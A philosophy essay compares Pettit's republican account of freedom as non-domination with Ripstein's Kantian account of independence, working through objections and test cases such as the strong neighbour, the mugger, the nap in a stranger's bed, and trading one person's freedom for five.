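Republicans have traditionally cared more about whether a person is free than about whether a particular choice is free. Being subject to someone's power in one choice does not make a person unfree in any serious sense. For example, a colleague who can decide at will whether the office window stays open dominates the others only in a small way. To identify the choices that matter to a person's freedom, Pettit uses the idea of basic liberties, which are the choices that are important for living well in a particular society and that everyone can enjoy at once under law. His examples include speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs, and owning and trading property.

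Pettit sets two conditions for counting a choice among the basic liberties. Everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time, which excludes driving on whichever side of the road one likes. It must also keep its appeal when many people exercise it, which excludes addressing a meeting whenever one pleases, since people don't enjoy speaking when everyone else is speaking too. Laws and customs have to shape the basic liberties to meet these conditions, by adopting a rule of the road or an order of speakers, and they also have to define property. So Pettit, like Ripstein, relies on law to settle what people own, but he uses a separate test to judge whether the law has done so acceptably.

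In Pettit's 2024 formula, a person is free if they enjoy non-domination across an adequate range of choices, thanks to an adequate level of protection, and if both the range and the protection are equal to what others enjoy. He measures adequacy by the eyeball test. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

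The test concerns a person's reasons for fear or deference, not their feelings. A timid person with full legal protection passes even if they tremble in front of the boss, and a slave fails even if they defiantly stare the master down. The reason must also come from someone's power to interfere. Someone who defers to a rich aunt because they want her affection has a reason to defer, but that reason doesn't show domination.

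The test also does not require perfect security. People may not need protection against trivial penalties, and social disapproval may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour without a special law. The test allows large inequalities too. Some people may travel by private aircraft while others take the bus, as long as nobody's wealth gives others cause to fear them. Even convicted prisoners may count as free persons on Pettit's account if they remain under the same system of protection as everyone else. This surprising result depends on the difference between free persons and free choices. Prisoners have lost many choices, but in a well-run prison nobody can command them at will.

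### Why domination comes in degrees

Pettit reads Paley as an early critic who thought that republicans treated freedom as all or nothing. In reply, Pettit lists five ways in which domination can vary. The power may be a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or a lasting one, like a husband's where the law puts wives under their husbands' authority. Its holder may use it or leave it unused. It may allow the holder to remove an option altogether, or only to attach a heavy or light penalty to it. The holder may face few or many obstacles and deterrents, so an employer who must give reasons to a tribunal dominates workers less than one who can dismiss them on the spot. And the holder may be more or less comfortable intruding on others.

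The last item is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. If an employer who hates dismissing people is therefore less able to do so, a kind character reduces domination, and a sufficiently kind master would hardly dominate at all. Pettit cannot mean that, because he says in the same chapter that however benevolent a husband or employer is, those under his power depend on his will remaining good. Perhaps he means something closer to incapacity, as when a person cannot bring themselves to hurt anyone, whereas ordinary kindness affects only what people want to do. But there is no sharp line between being unable to do something and being extremely unwilling to do it.

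Adding up how much undominated choice a person has would be very hard with five dimensions. Pettit gives this as one reason for treating the freedom of a person as a status that people either share equally or lack, rather than as a total. Two people with very different incomes and occupations can both have the status, just as both can be citizens.

### Non-domination as a goal

Pettit wrote in 2006 that republican theory requires "the promotion or maximization of freedom as nondomination". On this view, institutions should bring about non-domination, and policies are better the more of it they produce. He considers a society in which everyone can defend themselves or retaliate. People might dominate one another less, but they would waste a lot of effort in an arms race. A state that protects everyone can usually reduce domination further with less effort, provided that it does not dominate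 them itself. For Pettit, that requires citizens to control the state together.

Since non-domination is a goal, a government may have to tolerate some domination. Pettit's example is an unregulated workplace in which managers have power over staff. If leaving it unregulated makes the society more prosperous and reduces domination overall, the state may have reason not to intervene. He also describes a society whose shared religion favours putting wives under their husbands' power, and whose members would not say they had a common interest in ending this. In his 2006 terms, the state has no authority to act in such a case, because it would not be tracking interests that its citizens are ready to avow. Republicans can still complain that the wives are dominated.

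Unlike Love's Kantian view, Pettit's account does not rule out in advance subjecting one person to a master in order to free two others. But he makes equality part of the goal, and in 2026 he quoted Cicero's remark that liberty which is not equal throughout is not liberty at all. A policy that made a few people servants for everyone else's security would fail by Pettit's measure because it produced a worse result, whereas a Kantian would say that it violated the servants' rights whatever the result.

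### The probability objection

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a form of freedom as non-interference, think republicans have noticed something important but described it wrongly. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) explains that, on their account, only physical prevention makes a person unfree. An employer who fires a worker for giving a speech has not prevented the speech, but has prevented the worker from both giving it and keeping the job. Carter and Kramer count such combinations of actions when they measure how free people are. Interference that has not happened yet also counts, and Huseynli (2022) notes that liberals weigh it by its probability.

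In a hypothetical country, 1,000 workers each have a different employer, who may lawfully dismiss them for criticising the government. A hundred of the employers are vindictive and would dismiss a critic half the time. The other 900 never would. A worker who knows nothing about their employer's character therefore has a 5% chance of losing the job by speaking out. A new law that deterred nine in ten of these dismissals would reduce the chance to 0.5%. A government that cared only about reducing interference would have a strong reason to pass this law, even without a concept of domination.

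Carter's general claim, which he calls the equivalent-judgments thesis, is that liberal and republican freedom are different concepts but lead to the same judgments about how free people are and how a society should promote freedom. To explain this, Carter (2008) suggests in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that domination and interference may ultimately be the same phenomenon, or may be separate phenomena that tend to occur together.

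The two views disagree about the other 900 employers. Once we know that these employers would never dismiss a critic, the chance of interference is zero with or without the law. On the probability view, the law then adds nothing to their workers' freedom, whereas Pettit would say that it ends the workers' domination in that choice. The views disagree about the slave in the same way. Goldwater says that Carter and Kramer accept that, on their view, the unfreedom of slaves is contingent and a matter of likelihood, while Pettit thinks that slavery and unfreedom are connected by definition. Kramer defends the result with the example of a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his whole community but prefers to live alone in the hills. If there is hardly any chance that the giant will take over, Kramer sees little reason to call his neighbours unfree.

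Pettit's best-known reply concerns ingratiation. Suppose a worker with one of the vindictive employers flatters him until he is so fond of her that he would never dismiss her. Her chance of dismissal for speaking out falls from 50% to zero. If freedom depends on the probability of interference, she has made herself free by flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that prisoners can free themselves by coming to enjoy prison. The prisoners change their own preferences and the worker changes her employer's, but neither removes the obstacle to freedom. Pettit concludes that a choice is free only if it is open whatever the chooser prefers and whatever anyone else would prefer the chooser to do.

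Carter and Kramer can answer that the need for flattery itself reduces the worker's freedom. She may now be able to criticise the government and keep her job, but she still cannot do both without flattering her employer. Because that combination of actions remains closed to her, she is less free by their measure. This is a good answer to the example, but the hardest case is that of workers whose employers are naturally easy-going, since they do not have to flatter anyone. Pettit thinks that these workers depend on their employers' will just as much, and that flattery only makes the dependence easier to see. A critic can say that the example was troubling because of the flattery, and that the situation of workers who don't need to flatter is not objectionable.

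In 2026, Pettit separated two reasons for concern about another's power. The first is the risk of interference, from either an existing master or a possible future one, which gives people reason to worry in proportion to its likelihood. The second applies only to people who already have a master. They can complain of being under someone's power, and this complaint does not weaken as interference becomes less likely. Carter and Kramer can accept that this second complaint is serious while denying that it concerns a loss of freedom.

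Pettit's own account also seems to depend on probability. The eyeball test requires only enough protection to remove good reason for fear, and how reasonable a fear is surely depends partly on how likely the feared thing is. Moen describes Pettit's free people as knowing "with sufficiently high probability" that they could have taken any of their options without uninstructed interference. In a thesis on which Pettit commented, he concludes that Carter's equivalence holds for Pettit's version of republicanism, because protecting people to the level Pettit requires also promotes freedom as Carter and Kramer define it. Moen thinks republicans could avoid this conclusion only by counting fewer kinds of interference as losses of freedom and demanding firmer protection against the rest. That would mean shaping citizens' preferences more than a society with many ways of life could accept.

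If Moen is right, the dispute matters less for designing institutions than republicans have claimed. Lawmakers rarely know which masters will stay kind, so on either view they have reason to restrain all of them. The dispute still matters for a single relationship in which the master's goodwill is known and reliable. Carter and Kramer see almost no loss of freedom in that case, while Pettit sees domination.

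### List and Valentini's alternative

List and Valentini agree with Pettit that freedom must be robust, lasting even if the powerful change their minds, so a kind master's slave is unfree on their account too. But they object to Pettit's claim that interference doesn't make people unfree if it is not arbitrary. They think this exemption makes republican freedom moralised, meaning that we need moral judgements about constraints before we can say who is free.

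A speeding fine, for example, is interference in Pettit's sense, since it replaces the option of driving fast with that of driving fast and paying. Pettit says that the law does not dominate citizens if they share equally in controlling it. But a driver who voted against the speed limit had one vote among millions and lost. To say that this driver is not subject to someone else's will, we seem to need a view about how much control each citizen ought to have.

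List and Valentini's conception of freedom does not exempt non-arbitrary interference, as the republican one does. *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) quotes their definition of freedom to do something as "the robust absence of relevant constraints" on the ability to do it. They distinguish four kinds of theory, including their own. Berlin's counts only actual constraints, whether or not they are justified. Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin also considered only actual constraints, but used moralised definitions of freedom. Republicans require robust protection only against arbitrary interference, while List and Valentini require it against every relevant constraint.

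List and Valentini call their conception "freedom as independence", but it differs from Kant's idea in some cases. On their account, police who stop a thief make him less free, and whether they should stop him is a separate question. The same holds for a driver who is fined and for everyone who lives under a criminal code.

This keeps the definition free of moral judgements, but it also counts every constraint as a loss of freedom, including the laws needed to protect people robustly against their neighbours. Making people more secure against one another therefore means constraining them more. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) concludes that freedom as List and Valentini define it is impossible. He thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that the protection it requires is too vague to be sure.

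Pettit denies that his definition is moralised. He argues that whether those subject to a power can check it is a question of fact, and that people with different values can agree on the answer while disagreeing about how bad the domination is. He also allows that interference can reduce freedom even when it is morally right or the person welcomes it. In *Republicanism*, he says that a law under citizens' control still conditions their freedom, as a natural obstacle does, by narrowing what they can do, but does not compromise their freedom by putting them under another's will.

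This is convincing for relations between individuals. An admirer of the employer and a trade unionist can both find out whether a worker could challenge a dismissal, even if they disagree about whether the dismissal would be fair. The charge has more force where many people share control of a power, because someone must decide how large a share is enough for each of them. The charge also applies to the eyeball test, which refers to adequate protection and good reasons for fear. Two people could agree on every fact about who can dismiss whom and still disagree about whether a worker has enough protection to count as a free person.

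## What Pettit and Ripstein say about each other's account

Pettit and Ripstein have written very little about each other's account of freedom. Pettit has argued, citing Ripstein's work on Kant, that Kant held the republican idea of freedom. Most of their other remarks are in footnotes. Ripstein refers to Skinner and Pettit in a note to a 2004 article, and Pettit mentions Ripstein's Kantians in a note to his 2026 paper but sets their claims aside. Pettit was not among the four reviewers of *Force and Freedom* to whom Ripstein replied in 2012.

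### Ripstein's footnote on Skinner and Pettit

In *Authority and Coercion* (2004), Ripstein argues against a tradition he takes Mill to speak for. Writers in that tradition ask first what people ought to do, and then which of those things the state may force them to do. Ripstein thinks this order makes force very hard to justify, because almost nobody believes the state may force people to do something just because they ought to do it. He begins instead with how private people may treat one another. He writes that a slave with a benevolent master is "no less unfree", because every choice remains at the master's discretion.

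A republican could have written that sentence, and Ripstein acknowledges the connection two pages later, in a footnote about abortion. Defenders of reproductive rights often speak of a woman's freedom to decide what happens in her body. Ripstein says a follower of Mill must regard this as an abuse of language, because the only freedom such a person can see at stake is the freedom to end a pregnancy without interference. Ripstein himself thinks the intuitive idea is plainly one of freedom. He adds that Skinner has noted the Roman and early modern origins of "this idea of freedom as nondomination", and that Pettit discusses "a related idea of freedom as independence".

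These labels reverse today's usual usage by assigning "independence" to Pettit. In 2004, Ripstein evidently did not treat the two words as names for rival theories. But "related" is weaker than "the same", and he does not explain the relation. His example also fits his own account better than Pettit's. As he presents it, the woman's freedom depends on who decides what happens in her body. Pettit would ask who has the power to stop her and how well the law protects her against them.

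Other philosophers treat the two accounts as more alike than Ripstein does in this note. Valentini explains why Ripstein's slave is unfree by saying that the master's non-interference is fragile rather than robust, and refers the reader to Pettit. Zanitelli (2022), in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, calls Ripstein's own principle "freedom as non-domination". Pettit reports that Kolodny also tends to class Ripstein's Kantians as republicans. These classifications show how alike the accounts look to other philosophers, but they are not evidence of what Ripstein thinks about Pettit.

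### Pettit's claim that Kant was a republican about freedom

In *Two Republican Traditions* (2013), Pettit distinguished an older republicanism, which ran from Rome through the Italian cities to England and America, from a newer one that began with Rousseau and Kant. He argued that Rousseau and Kant disagreed with the older writers about institutions but kept the same idea of freedom.

Pettit (2024) repeats the claim more briefly in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, an essay about a philosopher who bases his own republicanism on a right to justification. In a footnote, he says that the independence Kant prioritised is "in effect, republican freedom as non-domination". In the main text, he finds his own conditions for being a free person reflected in the clause of Kant's innate right that requires each person's freedom to coexist with everyone else's.

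The parallel is only partial. Kant's clause requires that people's freedoms be equal and consistent with one another, as Pettit's basic liberties must be, but it does not mention protection or single out a range of choices that matter more than others. A reader who already accepts that Kant was a republican can find Pettit's conditions in the clause, but the clause is not evidence that Kant thought about protection.

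Pettit also thinks *Willkür* is better translated as "power of choice" than as the usual "choice". This is reasonable, since Kant used the word for a capacity, but the capacity is a power to set and pursue purposes, which is different from power over other people. The correction may therefore support Pettit's reading less than it seems to, even though people have a capacity when they are not using it. Kant's German also includes a participle, *nötigend*, so that freedom is literally independence from another's "compelling" power of choice. We cannot tell from the sentence alone whether Kant meant a will that is actually compelling someone or one that is in a position to do so. A master who never gives an order takes no freedom from the slave on the first reading, but makes him unfree from the start on the second.

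### Independence and independency

In his 2026 paper, Pettit leaves Kantian claims aside, but he explains why he avoids the word "independence". Skinner calls the republican idea "liberty as independence". Pettit prefers "independency", meaning not depending on the will of another, because he thinks "independence" suggests not depending on anything at all.

A patient who needs dialysis three times a week is far from self-sufficient, since she would die without the machine and the nurses who run it. She still has independency in this respect if she is entitled to the treatment and no doctor or manager can withdraw it at will. A hermit who grows all his own food may be nearly self-sufficient, but he lacks independency if the landowner can evict him at will.

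Pettit is explaining why he disagrees with Skinner's choice of word, and nothing in the note suggests that he is criticizing Kant. The independence in Kant's innate right is not self-sufficiency either, since it concerns only subjection to other persons. If anything, Pettit's "independency" is a good English word for what Kant had in mind.

Kant did give self-sufficiency a separate role, which English readers can easily miss because translators use "independence" for two German words. The innate right is to *Unabhängigkeit*, not depending on another's choice. Voting requires *Selbständigkeit*, standing on one's own feet, which Kant glossed in a 1793 essay with the Latin word for self-sufficiency, *sibisufficientia*. In that essay, a wig-maker who sells a finished wig can be a full citizen, but a barber who sells only his services cannot. Pettit's worry about the word therefore applies to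 Kant's theory of citizenship but not to the innate right, which the barber has as fully as anyone else.

### A good to produce or a limit on conduct

The real difference may seem to be that republicans treat freedom as a good for institutions to produce, while Kantians treat it as a limit on how anyone may act. Ripstein does not make this contrast in his note on Pettit, but Forst does, and Pettit's answer to Forst is relevant to Ripstein too. Forst thinks that a categorical right cannot rest on a theory that judges institutions by the good they do, because some other good might then outweigh the right. Pettit accepts that other goods may sometimes outweigh respect for persons, but he asks why that is a problem, since even someone who regards respect as a right might override it if killing one person were the only way to save millions. He adds that respect is an unusually demanding good,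 because people respect one another only if they would refrain from mistreatment in a wide range of circumstances, including when refraining did not suit them.

Pettit admits that this leaves a difference between the two accounts. The difference extends beyond catastrophes to the case of subjecting one person to a master in order to free two others. A Kantian right forbids this outright, while Pettit can reject it only by comparing the results.

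This difference does not refute Pettit's claim about Kant, because Pettit could say that he and Kant share an idea of freedom and disagree about what to do with it. Two doctors can agree about what health is even if one wants the state to produce as much of it as possible and the other insists only that nobody may damage anyone else's.

A Kantian could reply that freedom is not like health. As Zanitelli observes, Ripstein's definition of independence presupposes the difference between mine and yours, so independence itself includes a limit on other people's conduct. Pettit intends his own definition to work without a prior judgement about rights.

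Zanitelli also doubts that Ripstein treats freedom only as a limit. He finds two conceptions of freedom in Ripstein's work, legal and factual. People have legal freedom if private law, such as the law of property and contract, leaves them in control of whatever belongs to them, however little that is. They have factual freedom only if they do not depend on other people's choices to pursue any purpose at all. Ripstein appeals to factual freedom when he argues that the state must relieve poverty. But rules alone cannot guarantee it, because it also depends on luck and on how people's transactions turn out. Zanitelli adds that in a later book, *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein allows the state to replace part of the law of injuries with social insurance. He concludes that Ripstein has surrendered to the view he opposes, that private law is a means to some further goal.

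That conclusion is too strong. Ripstein's reason for relieving poverty is that laws cannot represent the will of all citizens if some depend entirely on others. This makes the absence of such dependence a condition of legitimate government, and a theory can set that condition without requiring the state to maximise an outcome or trade one person's dependence against another's. Zanitelli does show that Ripstein, like Pettit, cares about the position people end up in under the law as well as what individuals do to one another.

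### Whether Kant condemned unused power

Pettit and Ripstein agree that Kant condemned subjection to another person's will. If Kant's idea of freedom is the republican one, he must also have condemned unexercised power as such. It is harder to show that he did, partly because "power" can mean either authority or ability.

Suppose the law of one village lets the squire enter any house whenever he likes. In the next village, a locksmith can open any door without leaving a trace, although the law forbids it. Neither man ever enters anyone's house. By Kant's principle of innate equality, the squire's authority over the villagers' homes makes them unfree even if he never uses it. The locksmith has the ability to enter but no right to, so on this reading of Kant he would wrong his neighbours only by going in. Pettit's test is whether anything effectively checks the locksmith. If he knows that nobody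 could ever catch him, the legal ban does little to remove his power to interfere.

The slave's master has both the authority and the ability to interfere, so we cannot tell from the agreement about slaves which of the two Kant objected to. Valentini does not separate the two when she explains the case. She says that the master might easily have interfered, and adds in brackets that the law entitles him to.

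Ripstein is not entirely clear about this either. He writes that people are unfree if they need someone's permission to use their own means, which most naturally refers to authority. He adds that they are also unfree if another person "can" use their means without their consent, which could refer to what the law permits or to what the other person is able to do. Elsewhere in the article he seems to mean authority. Hart had suggested that creatures that had armoured shells and could live on air would not need laws against battery or much of our law of property. Ripstein replies that they would still wrong one another by trespassing, even if they rarely did it and could hardly be hurt. For Ripstein, the rule against trespass does not depend on how vulnerable anyone is, whereas vulnerability to interference is central to Pettit's account.

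Ripstein's discussion of unequal relationships points the same way. He asks whether a professor may get graduate students to help him move house or can the vegetables from his garden. He thinks this exploits the students when a lot depends on the academic relationship, even if it does them no harm and they agree to it. He objects to the professor using the students for his own ends, but does not say that the professor wrongs them merely by being able to help or hinder their careers. A republican would object to that ability too, unless the students had some check on it, even if the professor never used them in this way.

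Kant's writings give Pettit some support. In his early notes on the "yoke of necessity", Kant describes how terrible it would be to fall into the hands of a fellow creature who could compel one to do whatever it wanted. The words "could compel" describe an unused power. But these were private notes, written about thirty years before the *Doctrine of Right*, and the person they describe sounds like a slave or a serf, whose master would have authority as well as strength.

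In a more important passage of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that however good and law-abiding people may be, they can never be secure against violence from one another until they live under public law. The trouble therefore cannot be that someone is misbehaving, which is Pettit's view as well. But Kant's explanation is that without public law everyone has a right to do what seems right and good to them, whatever anyone else thinks. He objects to each person being entitled to be the judge, and a common judge would end that entitlement without making anyone weaker. Kant also says that people need assurance from others before they must respect others' goods, which suggests that what others are able and likely to do matters to him. Ripstein concedes that such remarks make Kant sound "alarmingly Hobbesian", as if justice depended on making it in everyone's interest, but he thinks we should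 read them in the light of Kant's account of freedom.

Pettit is therefore right that freedom, for Kant, is more than non-interference, because Kant objected to authority over other people even when nobody exercises it. The texts do not show that Kant objected in the same way to the mere ability to interfere. Pettit's phrase "in effect" is fair for a master whose power the law upholds, but too strong for someone like the locksmith, who can interfere but has no right to.

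## The two accounts tested on the same cases

In cases less extreme than slavery, Kantians and republicans differ over whether being able to interfere with people, without having the authority to, makes them unfree, whether people's interests help decide what counts as a violation, how much it matters if someone relies on another's generosity, and whether one person may lose freedom so that several others gain it. Ripstein and Pettit have published verdicts on only some of the cases below, so we infer the rest from their definitions.

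### A much stronger neighbour

Suppose a retired wrestler lives next door to a frail man called Tom, on a lane with no other houses. She could walk into his home, take what she liked and hold him down. The law forbids all of this, and she claims no right to do any of it. She has never interfered with him or his belongings.

Like the locksmith who could open any door, the wrestler can interfere with Tom but has no right to, so on the Kantian account he is independent of her. Love says that the Kantian view differs from Pettit's on this point, because it holds that one person can have uncontrolled power over another without violating the other's right to freedom. Love gives no example, but the wrestler is a natural one.

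For Pettit, whether the wrestler dominates Tom depends on the police, the locks and what people in the area would do. If she would face arrest, she cannot interfere at will, and Tom can look her in the eye without good reason for fear. If the nearest police station is three hours away and nobody would believe Tom, she dominates him whatever the law says. The two accounts agree about Tom if the law is effective, though for different reasons, and seem to disagree if it isn't.

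A Kantian can try to close this gap with Kant's argument that even good people need public law to assure them against one another. If nobody will enforce the law on the lane, Tom has no such assurance. The wrestler's good behaviour doesn't give him any, because it depends on her private decision.

Kantians therefore agree with Pettit that someone should police the lane, but they describe the problem differently. They argue that the wrestler lacks assurance too, although she needs it less, so the defect lies in the situation the neighbours share. Pettit holds that she dominates Tom, who does not dominate her. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Pettit also says that a victim of domination may have nobody to blame. In his view, the right party to complain to may be a bystander that could put things right, such as the state.

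*Domination and enforcement* questions whether a state could help at all. It describes a stateless society in which everyone is well motivated. Republicans say that people there would still dominate one another, since each could attack the others. The paper argues that a state would improve on this only if it gave people control that did not depend on possible dominators being willing to cooperate, and that no state can do this. Tom's protection, for instance, would depend on officers choosing to come when he called. The argument targets republicans, but a footnote suggests that something similar holds for Kantian arguments for state enforcement.

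Kantians can reply if they rely only on authority. Tom depends on someone's willingness in both cases, but the officers act under a common rule and the wrestler would not. This reply, however, makes the wrestler's strength irrelevant again. The Kantian moves closer to Pettit only if "assurance" means actual safety from stronger people, rather than a public rule and a common judge. But then the Kantian has adopted Pettit's concern with ability and faces the same objection.

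### Whether a mugger dominates

Republicans, too, could close the gap, by denying that ability alone is enough for domination. Gädeke (2020) does this in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*. In the case it discusses, a mugger points a gun at a walker in a park and demands their valuables. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates the walker, and in 2026 he used the case to show that even someone with little general power can dominate another person by seizing an opportunity.

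Gädeke argues that this verdict leads to a dilemma. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone in the park he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination becomes a kind of interference, which is the idea republicans wanted to get away from. Pettit requires that the power be ready for use and that its holder know he has it. This limits the mugger's domination to people he has seen, but Gädeke does not think it removes the difficulty.

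Gädeke solves this by distinguishing two kinds of ability to interfere. An opportunistic ability depends on circumstances such as an empty path, and disappears when somebody else turns up. A robust ability survives such changes because social norms and practices support it. Gädeke counts only robust abilities as domination. In a society of equals, a mugger whom the police would arrest is a danger to everyone in the park but dominates nobody. In a sexist society where men who mug women go unchallenged, the same mugger dominates the women he is aware of but not the men, although he could shoot either. Women in a park with no gunman still suffer what she calls systemic domination, because the same norms deny them equal standing even when no particular man has power over them.

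By this test, the wrestler does not dominate Tom if other people would stop her. The Kantian account reaches the same verdict for a similar reason, which concerns the two neighbours' standing rather than their physical strength. Gädeke doubts that any human could gain robust power over others unless third parties at least tacitly allowed it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien strong enough to need nobody's support.

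Her test still differs from one based on authority. In one of her examples, the law forbids rape, but courts almost never convict anyone and people treat a woman's refusal as part of flirting. Every man in this society has a robust ability to interfere with women, though none has a legal right over them. A Kantian who looks only at what the law permits would miss this, but one who asks whether the law is in force would not. Gädeke also thinks domination would be endemic in a state of nature, because the absence of institutions systematically favours the strong. So she would side with Pettit about Tom if the authorities have abandoned the lane, but with the Kantian if the nearest patrol merely happens to be busy tonight.

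This solution brings Gädeke closer to the Kantians on unused power but further from them on single acts of violence. The victim of a mugger in a society of equals has surely suffered a wrong to their freedom, and Gädeke's account of domination does not explain it. Love argues more generally against republicans that murder and assault violate people's freedom even where "domination" is not a natural word for them, and that the Kantian right covers such acts as well as relationships of subordination. Pettit can answer Love in the mugger's case because he counts it as domination.

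### What was wrong with the nap

Ripstein imagines a stranger who naps in an absent owner's bed and leaves no trace. For Ripstein, the stranger wrongs the owner simply by using the bed without permission. Under Pettit's definitions, the nap counts as interference because it changes the owner's options. Owners can normally choose to leave a bed empty, but the nap replaced that option with leaving it for the stranger to sleep in. Pettit's rule for telling options apart counts these as different because the difference matters in most societies, by convention if not to the owner.

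The interference is very slight, however, and Pettit says free people don't need protection against every trivial burden. Pettit would have more reason to worry about how the stranger got in. Someone who can enter the house at will could also read the owner's letters or wait behind the door, and he has this power even on days when he stays away.

If the stranger moves abroad the next morning and the owner replaces the lock, Ripstein's complaint about the nap is as strong as before. Pettit's main concern, the stranger's power to enter, is now in the past. The owner could still raise it on learning the facts, because Pettit says that people who discover they were once subject to another's power can recognise that they were not fully free at the time. If the stranger instead finds a way in but never uses it, Ripstein has no wrong to complain of, but on Pettit's account this standing power is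 worse than one harmless nap.

In another version, neither the owner nor anyone else in that society cares who uses the bed. By Pettit's rule, leaving the bed empty and leaving it for someone to sleep in are then the same option, so the nap is not interference. On Ripstein's account, not caring is different from giving permission, and the stranger has still used the bed for a purpose the owner never agreed to. Pettit's verdict is more natural here. A Kantian could also reach it by treating a settled custom as a standing permission, but then what people care about would help determine when one person has wronged another.

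Republicans can get closer to Ripstein by counting control of one's home among the basic liberties. Pettit's list already includes managing one's own affairs and having access to material resources. Unauthorised use of a bedroom would then count against the owner's freedom even if it did no harm. This gives the right verdict on the ordinary nap, but not for Ripstein's reason. Pettit lists choices because they are important for living well in a particular society, so the list can change. He quotes the historian Valentina Arena, who describes the Roman liberties as the choices that Romans considered necessary for a free life.

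So interests have a role in Pettit's theory before anyone violates a right, even though a particular violation may not set back any interest. This gives Pettit an advantage in comparing wrongs. He can explain why a doctor's needless intimate examination of an unconscious patient is so much worse than touching a sleeper's hair, a difference Ripstein finds hard to explain.

### The rival shop and the rich neighbour

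Ripstein thinks that Sam, whose cheaper shop takes John's customers, does John no wrong. Pettit reached the same verdict on such cases in *Republicanism*, but for a different reason. He allowed that one seller might interfere with another by undercutting them. But if neither has much more bargaining power than the other, the second seller can undercut the first in turn, and neither is permanently exposed to the other.

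Pettit's reason applies only when the two sellers are roughly equal. Suppose Sam's shop belongs to a chain that can afford to sell at a loss for years, and the chain's regional manager can put almost any small shop in the county out of business by opening a branch next door. She likes John, so she doesn't open one on his street. For Ripstein, John is as independent as ever, because she has a right to open a shop there and his customers are not among his means. By Pettit's reasoning, John seems to stay in business by her permission, since he could never undercut her in return.

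*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom, then markets put most people in the world in the position of slaves. This conclusion is too hasty as an objection to Pettit's current view. A competitor who might appear one day is not yet an agent with power over John, and a grocer who overcharges customers will lose them to the grocer across the road. The objection is stronger where many people depend on a single employer or buyer and have nowhere else to go.

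Dependence on gifts is harder for both accounts. Ada, a widow, can't afford her medicine, and a wealthy neighbour pays for it every month. He owes her nothing and may stop at any time. To keep his favour, Ada laughs at his jokes and never mentions that his dog keeps her awake. She seems clearly dependent on his goodwill, yet neither account plainly makes her unfree. On Ripstein's account, the neighbour decides only what to do with his own money. Pettit's eyeball test does not count deference that comes from wanting someone's patronage.

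Suppose the neighbour says he will stop paying for Ada's medicine unless she drops her objection to his house extension. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the medicine she has been getting, he has replaced her option of objecting and keeping the medicine with one of objecting and losing it, which is interference. If the baseline is what he owes her, he is only offering to continue a gift on new terms.

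In a case called "Car Wash", a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or lose the job. Kolodny thinks the boss does not leave the employee with worse choices than the employee is entitled to, so the republican definition cannot explain what is wrong. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this is an ordinary threat. Until the boss spoke, the employee could keep the job without washing the car, just as the mugger's victim could keep both money and life. But Icardi agrees with Kolodny that Pettit's account has trouble with exploitative offers. An employer who offers an unemployed person terrible pay and conditions adds an option that the person may refuse. Pettit's definition does not count this as interference, even if the employer is taking advantage of the person's need.

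In his latest comment on the starting point, Pettit says that Kolodny's analysis of interference is "not very different" from his own view. Kolodny analyses interference as either invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. If Pettit accepts this, he needs to know what people are entitled to before he can say who has interfered with them. His theory would then share the feature of Ripstein's that Valentini called circular.

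He could instead start from what people can normally expect. That would fit his claim that domination is a question of fact, and it would explain why the neighbour has power over Ada before he makes any demands. But then a generous neighbour would dominate her, while a miser who never gave her anything would not. Kantians avoid this odd result by denying that either neighbour violates her independence.

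Defenders of both accounts say the state must relieve poverty, so they can agree on a remedy. In 2026, Pettit gave two reasons for it. People need resources to exercise their basic liberties, whether they were born with a limited ability to earn or a new technology has made their skills worthless. Welfare laws also stop others from using people's need to draw them into contracts that would leave them dominated. If the state paid for Ada's medicine, she could complain about the dog. That would solve her problem in practice, but neither side has shown that the neighbour himself makes her unfree while she waits for the state to pay.

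### One person's freedom for five

A landowner keeps five labourers in bondage, and nobody is strong enough to make him release them. He offers to free all five if the village gives him Mary, an orphan, to serve him for life.

On the Kantian view, the village must refuse, whatever the result. Love adds that Pettit's framework cannot give anyone a right against a particular form of domination, because its only goal is to minimise domination overall. If Love is right, Pettit should recommend the exchange, since it would leave one person dominated instead of five.

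Pettit's insistence on equality does not rule out the exchange. The village is unequal before and after it, and fewer people lack the status of a free person afterwards. His account of public power gives him a better defence. He holds that a state dominates its citizens if it has a discriminatory power, meaning it can treat any individual as it likes without treating similar cases alike. A village council that could give Mary away could give anyone away, so everyone would have good reason to fear it, and the exchange would increase domination.

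This explains why a republican state should never have such a power, and it covers most real cases. It does not cover a ferryman who secretly trades one sleeping passenger for five captives and then retires. Nobody else becomes less secure, and judged by its results, the trade is better than no trade. Pettit could say that his theory is about institutions, not ferrymen, but then it does not explain why the ferryman wrongs his passenger.

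Other republicans give up the comparison. Love mentions a growing group who think that rights are essential to understanding freedom from domination. These republicans can keep Pettit's definition and add that everyone has a right against domination, which others may not trade away. Love believes they would do better to adopt the Kantian framework, but they can protect Mary and the passenger as fully as Kantians do without accepting Ripstein's definition of independence. The disagreement about Mary is therefore about how people should respond to the value of freedom, not about what freedom is.

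The Kantian prohibition also faces a difficult case, in which rescuers on their way to free five captives meet a farmer who would innocently give them away, so they lock him in his barn for an hour. Ripstein justifies force against a kidnapper by the victim's right to be free, but the captives have no such right against the farmer, so the rescuers seem to wrong him. Yet it is hard to believe that they should have turned back. A Kantian might distinguish an hour's restraint from a lasting relationship of subordination, which Love calls categorically impermissible. But if rescuing five people can justify taking an hour of one person's freedom, the Kantian has to explain why it cannot justify taking a day or a year.

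### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that a defender of the account has given on that kind of case, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the definitions.

| Case | Kantian independence | Republican non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neighbour, law effective | Tom is free (inferred) | Tom is free (inferred) |
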